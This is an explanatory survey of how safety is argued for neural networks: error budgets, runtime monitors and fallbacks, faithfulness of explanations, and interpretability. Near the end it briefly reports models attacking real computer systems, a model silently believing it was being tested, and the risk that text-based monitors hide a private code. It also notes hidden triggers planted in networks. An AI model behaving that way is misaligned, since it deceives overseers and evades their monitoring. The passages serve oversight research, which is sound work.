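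An uncertainty wrapper gives a numerical uncertainty estimate for one answer, whereas conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that wrappers gave the more reliable estimates. They also found that combining the two methods produced the prediction sets that adapted best to different conditions.

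### Counting the cases outside the list

Developers can't test a network on a representative sample of everything outside its operational design domain. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, therefore count every outside case as an error. In their example, a car in Germany may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. They assume that 0.05% of uses fall outside the approved conditions, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or Germany has redesigned its signs. The error rate inside the approved conditions can then be at most

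- (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%.

A simple position check recovers part of the lost error allowance. If half of the uses outside the operating conditions happen abroad and GPS detects 99% of those, only about 0.025% of all uses still automatically count as errors, and the network's own allowance rises to about 0.175%.

Mistakes in the test labels have a larger effect. With perfect labels and no use outside the approved conditions, the network has to miss fewer than 149 signs in a test of 100,000. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it has to miss fewer than 64, because each wrong label could hide a real miss. Kläs and colleagues note that developers usually can't derive the share of cases outside the approved conditions from statistics alone and need pessimistic estimates from experts.

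### From perception errors to a proof about the whole system

Whether an error does harm depends on what the system does next. An aircraft that misjudges its position by 30 centimetres may correct itself a moment later, but a run of errors in the same direction could push it off the runway. Researchers often study this with TaxiNet, an experimental network for steering aircraft on the ground. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

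No verifier can cover every picture that a camera might take of a runway. Researchers can instead replace the camera and the network with a simple error model, in which the estimate equals the true distance x plus an error v. Tests supply a limit on v, and a proof covers the rest. If the controller removes half of the estimated distance at each step, the next distance is

- x − (x + v)/2 = (x − v)/2.

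With errors of at most 0.4 metres, an aircraft that starts 1 metre from the line is at most 0.7 metres away after one step and 0.55 metres after two. The bound keeps shrinking towards 0.4 metres, so the aircraft stays well within the 1.5-metre limit.

The proof gives a tighter bound if the error limit depends on the aircraft's position. For example, errors might reach 0.4 metres only when the aircraft is more than 0.5 metres from the line, and stay within 0.1 metres when it is closer. After three steps, the aircraft is at most 0.475 metres from the line, so the smaller error limit applies from then on and the bound on its distance shrinks towards 0.1 metres.

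Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, automate this approach. They divide the system's possible states into regions and record the largest perception error in each region on each test run. Recording only the largest error avoids treating related errors within a run as independent. Conformal prediction turns these records into an error limit for each region. For 95% confidence over a whole run, the risks assigned to the regions must add up to 5%. A search algorithm chooses the regions and divides the risk between them, giving priority to states the system visits often or early, since early uncertainty grows over the run. A verifier then calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within their limits.

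The researchers tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures. With seven regions, the calculated ranges for the car's position over 90 steps had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from another method, whose error limits vary with time instead of position. The narrower ranges took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the other method. With only two or three regions, the new method did worse than the other method's best result.

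The other test used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. Here the calculated areas were almost equal, at 2.456 and 2.469 square metres. The new method proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the rival method. Its error limits held on 97.5% of test runs, while the limits that gave the rival method its smallest area held on 94.6%, just short of the 95% target.

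The blurred pictures in the Mountain Car task differed from the network's training pictures, but the runs used to set the error limits contained the same blur. If fog appeared instead, the limits would no longer be valid, and the researchers would have to collect new runs.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A system can check the operating conditions on its list directly, with a clock, a rain gauge or GPS. Out-of-distribution detectors look for unlisted changes by comparing inputs with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes one kind that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds images well when they resemble its training examples, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar image.

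*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends checking the whole stream of inputs as well as each input individually. If the share of low-flying aircraft rose from a tenth to a half, for example, each aircraft's track might still look ordinary.

A detector's detection rate in the laboratory is a weak guide to how many unfamiliar cases it will catch in use. Researchers can test it on images from another collection, but those images don't represent everything a camera might record. Kläs and colleagues conclude that developers can measure a detector's false alarms and compare it with other detectors, but can't justify an absolute detection rate. They recommend these detectors as a last line of defence and doubt that the detectors should count towards a numerical error limit.

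A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also miss the network's errors. The aircraft network's 12 errors all occurred in conditions that its developers had chosen to test, so even a perfect detector might have missed every one. An airliner with a new paint scheme could trigger an alarm even if the network labels it correctly. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar images and checks one image a second raises 36 false alarms an hour.

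Developers can do better if they know roughly what change to expect. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing with a network trained on clear mornings. When rain started 20 seconds into each run, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft left the runway all 20 times.

Their remedy is to record trial runs in the new conditions and note the detector's score at the moment when the network's error first exceeds what the controller can tolerate. They then set the alarm threshold low enough to catch most of these failures. The chance of missing a failure on a later run is at most

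- δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where δ is the share of misses that the developers accept, n is the number of recorded failures and D is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the later failures differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded failures, a δ of 4% and no difference in conditions, the limit is 5%. With only 19 failures, the middle term alone uses up the 5%. Developers can't calculate D for conditions they have not yet met, so the guarantee is firm only if the conditions stay as they were in the trials. A poor detector doesn't invalidate it, but it causes more false alarms.

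### Switching to the fallback in time

Once a monitor detects a problem, something safe has to take over. The Simplex architecture, a design for runtime assurance that dates from the 1990s, has four parts:

- a complex controller, such as a neural network, which normally runs the system
- a monitor, which watches for danger
- a switching rule, which determines when the complex controller loses control
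- a simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified

The safety argument holds even if the network is poor, as long as the system switches to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If it points 5 degrees away from the runway's direction, it also moves 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. The system must therefore switch while the aircraft is more than 2.2 metres from the runway's edge, with an allowance for delay.

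Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* how large that allowance must be. If stopping takes h seconds and the monitor observes the system every ε seconds, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish in less than ε. For the taxiing aircraft and a monitor that observes twice a second, each check must look 6 seconds ahead. Half a second covers the check itself, and another half-second covers the wait for the next result, while the system still relies on the previous one. The warning then always leaves the full 5 seconds for stopping, provided the monitor's prediction includes everything the aircraft could do in that time. Each check is also far smaller than a proof about every possible state, because it covers only the states the system can reach in the next few seconds.

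*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration of runtime assurance for camera-guided taxiing. Collins Aerospace based it on a Boeing system, with support from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The preferred monitor uses GPS to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. If GPS fails or becomes less accurate than the camera, a conventional image-processing program looks for the painted line. If neither is available, inertial sensors track the aircraft's movement from the last good estimate. Another monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which helps determine when to give control back.

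The monitors can leave the speed alone, slow the aircraft or stop it. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and greatly shortens the stopping distance. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft in the earlier example would need only 6.25 metres to stop and would move half a metre sideways. Slowing down also avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft can be a hazard.

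To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They did the same at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. These runs show that the design can catch such errors, but they are too few to establish how often it would fail.

The F-16 fighter has a comparable safeguard against mistakes by human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. If an aircraft diving at 200 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it follows a curve with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres. It loses about 134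 metres of height in the pull-up and another 100 metres during a one-second roll beforehand. The system therefore has to act at least 234 metres above the ground, plus a margin for map errors. It acts as late as it safely can, so that it doesn't interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

### Where the safeguard fails

Climbing is nearly always a safe fallback for an F-16, but many systems don't have one that is safe so often. Landing makes sense for a drone whose vision has failed, unless it is above a busy road. Sinha and colleagues' controller therefore plans two routes at every step, one towards the goal and one to a place where the drone is safe without vision. Both routes begin with the same move, so the fallback is still available if vision fails during that move. In a simulation, the drone slowed down before a road and crossed only when it had a fallback route to the far side.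 When a drone planned its fallback only after its vision had failed, it came down on the road.

For the air-defence unit, the obvious fallback is to hold fire until the operator has identified the aircraft. This protects an airliner, but if the aircraft is about to attack, waiting may be as dangerous as a wrong label. No monitor can remove that danger, so the unit still depends on the network's own error limit.

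A monitor can also fail in the same conditions as the network. If the aircraft network is wrong on 1% of tracks at night or in rain, and a monitor independently misses a tenth of those errors, 0.1% of the tracks get a wrong label without a warning. But if heavy rain causes half the errors and also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the figure is at least 0.5%. Tesla's system, for example, often failed to detect that glare or dust was impairing its own cameras. GPS and inertial monitors reduce this risk for taxiing because they don't use the camera.

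Aircraft labelling has no such easy alternative. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. A program that could reliably detect wrong "military" labels would have to do much of the same classification as the network.

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but leaves less time for the fallback, so developers have to choose a threshold that users will tolerate and that still leaves the system enough time to stop.

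### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

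Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. After the November order, it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets.

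Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this weakness, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and entering a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. The order in effect removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain, although the incidents involved only construction zones and police vehicles. A narrower ban would have been harder to enforce, because a car can determine from its position that it is on a freeway but may have to detect a new lane closure with the same perception system that handled closures badly. Pulling over is also harder on a freeway than on a city street, because traffic is faster and there may be no safe place to stop.

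The ban remains until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The company told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests in the meantime with specialists behind the wheel.

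## Making a network's decisions interpretable

When the aircraft network mislabels an airliner, a fallback may prevent any harm, but the developers still need to find out why. If the network was reacting to a bright sky, it will probably repeat the error on the next bright day. Developers who knew this could test the network on bright skies and set a separate error limit for them, or exclude them from the operating conditions.

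McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish local explanations of a single output from global explanations of the whole model. An operator needs a local explanation before acting on a label, and an accident investigator needs one afterwards. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system can also use a global one. McDermid and colleagues add that these methods describe how a network reached its output but don't justify acting on it. Any justification has to come from the people who chose the training data and approved the design.

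All these uses require a faithful explanation, one that describes what the network actually computed. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because it may lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

### Maps of the pixels that mattered

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. In the small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang worked through by hand, inputs of 1 and 0.5 gave a first output of 3. Near that point, the output equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, so the gradient is 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. If x₂ were larger than x₁, one ReLU would return zero and the output would be x₁ + x₂, so raising x₂ would increase the output instead of lowering it. A gradient that is exact at one point can therefore have the wrong sign a short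 distance away.

Gradient maps of photographs look noisy, so researchers have developed alternatives. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the ReLUs. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's later layers to highlight broad regions.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

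Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. A map that neatly outlines an aircraft may therefore show nothing about why the network classified it as military.

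*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task, so failing them does not prove that a saliency method is unreliable. On images made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the modified test.

Another way to test a map is to delete the highlighted pixels and see how far the network's score falls. But the score may fall only because an image with holes in it looks unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the result also depends on how many pixels the tester removes at once and what replaces them. It cites earlier researchers who retrained the network after each deletion and found that several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. According to the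 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), measures of faithfulness often disagree, and a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM can score higher on them than maps from leading methods.

### Dividing the credit between features

Shapley values assign each input feature a share of the credit for a score. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each player adds. For a network with n features, the value of feature i is

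- φᵢ = the sum, over every set S of the other features, of (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S and i) − v(S)).

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the network's average score when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the average score when feature i is revealed.

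Suppose the aircraft network uses two features, and an aircraft is flying low without a civil identification code. The average "military" scores are:

- with neither feature known, 0.10
- with only the missing code known, 0.30
- with only the low height known, 0.20
- with both known, 0.88

The missing code raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.68 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.44. The low height raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.58 if it comes second, so its value is 0.34. The two values add up to 0.78, the difference between the aircraft's score and the average score.

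With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this, usually estimates the values from a sample of them. Developers also have to choose where the values for the unknown features come from. They can draw these from all aircraft, which may create impossible combinations, or only from aircraft that share the known features, which can give credit to a feature the network ignores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley explanations for high-stakes decisions, notes that the explanations' faithfulness varies significantly with this choice, and that some versions can contradict what experts know about the subject.

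### What an attribution can hide

A positive Shapley value is not reliable evidence that increasing the feature would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limitation applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' values add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

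The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose two networks use only an aircraft's closing speed. Both score this aircraft 0.6, and both have an average score of 0.4, so completeness requires the attribution to speed to be 0.2 in both. Yet a slightly higher speed might raise one network's score and lower the other's.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider, for many features, a user who must choose between two descriptions of the network's behaviour near an input, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". They measure how often the user correctly recognises each description when it is true. If the networks being considered are flexible enough, the two rates add up to at most 100% in the worst case, the same total as tossing a coin.

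Attributions might be more reliable for real networks than in the worst case, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tried to predict from the attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods were much more accurate on some tabular data sets, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

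A more reliable approach is to change the feature and run the network again. Suppose the output has a Lipschitz constant of L, which limits how steeply it can change with a feature. To detect whether changes of up to δ in that feature can move the output by at least ε, a user can try n random changes. The chance of detecting such an effect is at least

- 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With an L of 1, a δ of 0.05 and an ε of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten features that may act together. That many runs is practical for an investigation after an accident but may be too slow for an operator with seconds to decide.

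### DARPA's programme and later findings

In 2017, DARPA began a four-year programme called Explainable AI. Eleven teams developed explanation methods, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme started from the assumption that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain.

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's own summary, Turek reports that one team used an explanation method to check whether a network was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training. This raised the network's accuracy at telling apart similar types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another team built a tool that helped people find triggers an attacker had hidden in a network. As of September 2020, people with the tool did better than automated detectors alone.

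About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks that were hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder users. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The studies don't show that the explanations were faithful to the network, because people can like an explanation that misdescribes it. The programme ended in 2021 without finding one method that suited every kind of user.

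*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds to the doubts about ranking features by proving that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose speed and engine heat nearly always rise together. Developers could retrain the aircraft network and get one that is equally accurate but relies on heat instead of speed. A faithful ranking would then have to change, so it could not be stable. Reporting the two features as tied avoids this conflict.

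*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 patterns of activity inside a language model by changing each pattern and comparing the effect with the importance SHAP had assigned to it. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, and SHAP's values did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. SHAP can therefore suggest where to look first, but an investigator would still have to confirm the cause by experiment.

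### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a widely cited 2019 article that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a network on every input could replace the network. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also disputed that readable models must be less accurate. A few rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use.

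Additive models are a common readable design. They compute a separate function of each feature and add the results:

- score = constant + f₁(speed) + f₂(height) + f₃(closing angle).

Each function may be a small neural network, but it has only one input, so developers can plot it as a curve and inspect all of it. The curves are the model itself, so they show exactly how it computes its output. Shapley values also work well here, because linearity and completeness make each feature's Shapley value equal to the height of its curve minus the curve's average height.

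Making a model interpretable can reveal errors before anyone uses it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was about as accurate as less interpretable models, but it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have put those patients in danger. Because asthma had its own term in the model, the researchers could see the problem and correct it.

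Additive models can't represent the effect of features that matter mainly in combination. In the earlier example, a missing code added 0.20 to the score on its own and 0.68 when the aircraft was also known to be flying low. An additive score would rise by the same amount in both cases. Designers can add terms for pairs of features and still draw each term as a coloured grid. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further with a network that scores groups of features and adds up the scores. The paper proves that attributions to single features can't describe even some very simple functions of correlated features, whereas attributions to groups can.

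Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or speed. A curve for one pixel would be uninformative, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. Some designers use larger pieces of the image instead. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier that people can interpret patch by patch. The classifier's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passed the test that guided backpropagation had failed.

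### Concepts that a person can correct

A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have named, then uses only those predictions to choose an answer. The aircraft network might estimate from a camera image whether an aircraft carries weapons and whether it has airline markings. A simple formula could then combine the two:

- raw score for "military" = 4 × weapons − 4 × markings.

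Suppose glare hides the markings on an airliner, and the network mistakes its engines for missiles. It scores the concept "weapons" at 0.7 and "markings" at 0.1. These give "military" a raw score of 2.4. If the raw score for "civil" is zero, softmax turns this into a score of 0.92 for "military". An operator who can see the markings sets that concept to 1. The raw score drops to −1.2 and the softmax score to 0.23, so the label changes to "civil". The operator has corrected the decision without understanding the rest of the network, and the developers have learned that glare interferes with detecting markings.

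Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in 2020. Their networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones at grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and a few percentage points less accurate at identifying birds. Correcting concepts improved the predictions on both tasks. But the training images needed labels for every concept as well as for the final answer, which makes the data more expensive. People also have to think of the right concepts. If military and civil versions of an aircraft differ only in an antenna that nobody listed as a concept, the bottleneck should prevent the network from telling them apart.

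The bottleneck's explanation may be misleading, because a concept score can take many values and so can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. During training, the network could learn to give airliners a weapons score of 0.11 and unarmed military transports a score of 0.13. An operator would read both scores as "no weapons", but the next layer can use the difference to pick the label.

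Researchers call this concept leakage. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept scores carry such hidden information and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it. Leakage also makes corrections less dependable, because an operator who changes a score from 0.13 to 0 also erases the hidden information. Designers can force each score to be exactly 0 or 1, which leaves much less room for hidden information, but accuracy then falls if the list of concepts is incomplete.

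### Explanations backed by proof

A verifier can identify a set of inputs that is enough to settle a decision. Suppose the network gives the label c to an input v. A set of features S is a sufficient explanation if

- for every allowed input x that agrees with v on all the features in S, the network's label for x is c.

A set of features is irreducible if fixing their values guarantees the network's label, whatever the values of the other features, and removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. For one track, a verifier might prove that the missing code and the low height guarantee the label "military", whatever the aircraft's speed and direction. If the irreducible set for an image contained only its brightness, the developers would have found a serious fault.

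The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value:

1. Pick a feature and let it vary over its allowed range.
2. Ask a verifier whether the label can now change.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had a turn.

The features that are still fixed form the explanation. If the verifier runs out of time while checking a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed, so the guarantee still holds but the set may be larger than necessary. Trying the features in a different order can give a different irreducible set. Finding the smallest such set is harder because it means comparing many combinations.

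These explanations can be used to check Shapley values. A feature is irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the irreducible sets. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can still have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one, even in functions whose inputs and output are all true or false. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases of this in both exact Shapley values and SHAP's estimates.

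Suppose, for example, that a program gives every aircraft that sends a civil code a threat level of 1. Among aircraft without a code, low-flying ones get level 4 and high-flying ones get level 0. A high-flying aircraft with a code gets level 1, and the code alone guarantees this. If all four combinations are equally common, the average level is 1.5 when nothing is known about the aircraft, 1 when only its code is known, and 0.5 when it is known only to be flying high. Revealing the code first therefore lowers the average by 0.5, and revealing it second raises the average by 0.5. The code's Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, which is zero. The height gets a value of −0.5, although changing it would not affect this aircraft's level.

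The Shapley calculation is correct, but it compares this aircraft with the average one. Someone who wants to know what settled the decision needs the sufficient explanation.

Proof-backed explanations are practical only for small networks, because each input feature requires a separate proof. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, would require five proofs, while a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit requires 784. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires 50,176, which would take almost six days at ten seconds each. In 2019, the first exact methods handled networks with only about 20 hidden nodes. VeriX, a 2023 system by Min Wu and colleagues, produced explanations for larger networks that read digits and traffic signs or guide a taxiing aircraft. It does this by limiting how much each pixel deemed unimportant can change, so a larger change to those pixels might still alter the answer.

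An explanation can also be faithful but hard to use. If the irreducible set contains half the pixels in an image, an operator learns little from it. Sets tend to be large when the free features can take impossible combinations of values, because the proof has to cover those as well.

### From a mechanism to a proved accuracy

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. A plausible account of the algorithm may still be wrong or incomplete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) devised a demanding test of such accounts in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, based on the idea that a good account should make it easier to prove how accurate the network is.

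The experiment used 151 small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, each trained to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists was 99.92%.

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each item in a list influences the output. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, almost regardless of the order of the list, and then copy the number that gets the most. In the list 20, 7, 3, 12, the 20 gets almost 20,000 times as much attention as the 12, so the network outputs 20.

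Running the network on every list would prove its exact accuracy without any knowledge of this mechanism, but would take about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network mixes the contributions of the numbers in proportion to their attention. A mixture of 7s and 3s can't distort the answer more than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on lists made only of 20, 12 and 7, and on lists made only of 20, 12 and 3, with the 12 always last, it is also right on 20, 7, 3, 12. The proof therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and it reduces the number of checks further by assuming the least favourable order for each list. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer.

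Still shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. They may treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, or assume that attention depends only on a number's size. These simplifications are slightly inaccurate, so the proof has to allow for whatever error would do the most damage. The bounds here are averages over the 151 networks:

| Method of proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
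| Run the network on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify attention and a minor path through the network | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Group the smaller numbers, but bound related terms more crudely | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and the rows differ only in how much the proof can guarantee. The proof in the last row omits an algebraic step that separates the average of a quantity from its variation. Without that step, the proof has to combine worst cases that can't occur together, much as interval propagation does.

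The bounds also measure how faithful the account is. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that followed the simple rule for attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade an account of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. A vague or incorrect account leaves more of the network unexplained, and the proof must rely on worst-case assumptions about that part.

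The main obstacle to using this on larger networks is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified the tables of weights that together determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. Large networks have many layers in which such errors could build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, and suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

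In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of their networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%, about three times faster than by trying every input. Earlier researchers' explanations of such networks were too incomplete to yield a useful bound. A group led by Chun Hei Yip worked on a kind of layer that most language models contain but the number-comparing networks lacked.

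Unlike all these tasks, the aircraft network's task has no exact specification, so even a complete account of the network's mechanism would not prove that the network is accurate on real tracks. The account could still reveal that the network relies on the brightness of the sky.

### Reading large models

Researchers have no comparably complete account of any large language model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers' hopes rose in 2023, when they began to find combinations of neurons, called features, that seemed to match recognisable concepts. By 2025, results on full-sized models had disappointed them. Different teams obtained different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to represent God might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Features generally did no better than simpler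 methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

Leading laboratories have since changed their aims. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, instead of seeking a full account of the models' mechanisms.

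Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers have often monitored language models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but newer models can do more of that reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Models have also misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems. Investigators need to establish why, and the written record may not contain the cause.

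*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe a list of its internal numbers in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the pair scores. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers used independent methods to support their findings.

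The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which a phrase means one thing to a human reader but encodes something else for the copy that rebuilds the numbers, a problem similar to leakage in a concept bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation. They also found that AI agents investigating a model with a planted fault did better with the tool than without it.

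Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations in its products, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. As with detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a detection rate that developers measure on planted faults may not hold for unplanned ones.

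## Whether people catch more errors when shown explanations or uncertainty

Many safety arguments rely on a person to notice when a neural network is wrong. If the aircraft network labels an airliner "military", for example, the operator must notice the mistake and overrule it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, weakens this safeguard. Experiments with thousands of people only partly support developers' hope that explanations or statements of uncertainty will help people tell good outputs from bad ones.

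### Explanations

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing model. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model priced the strangest apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

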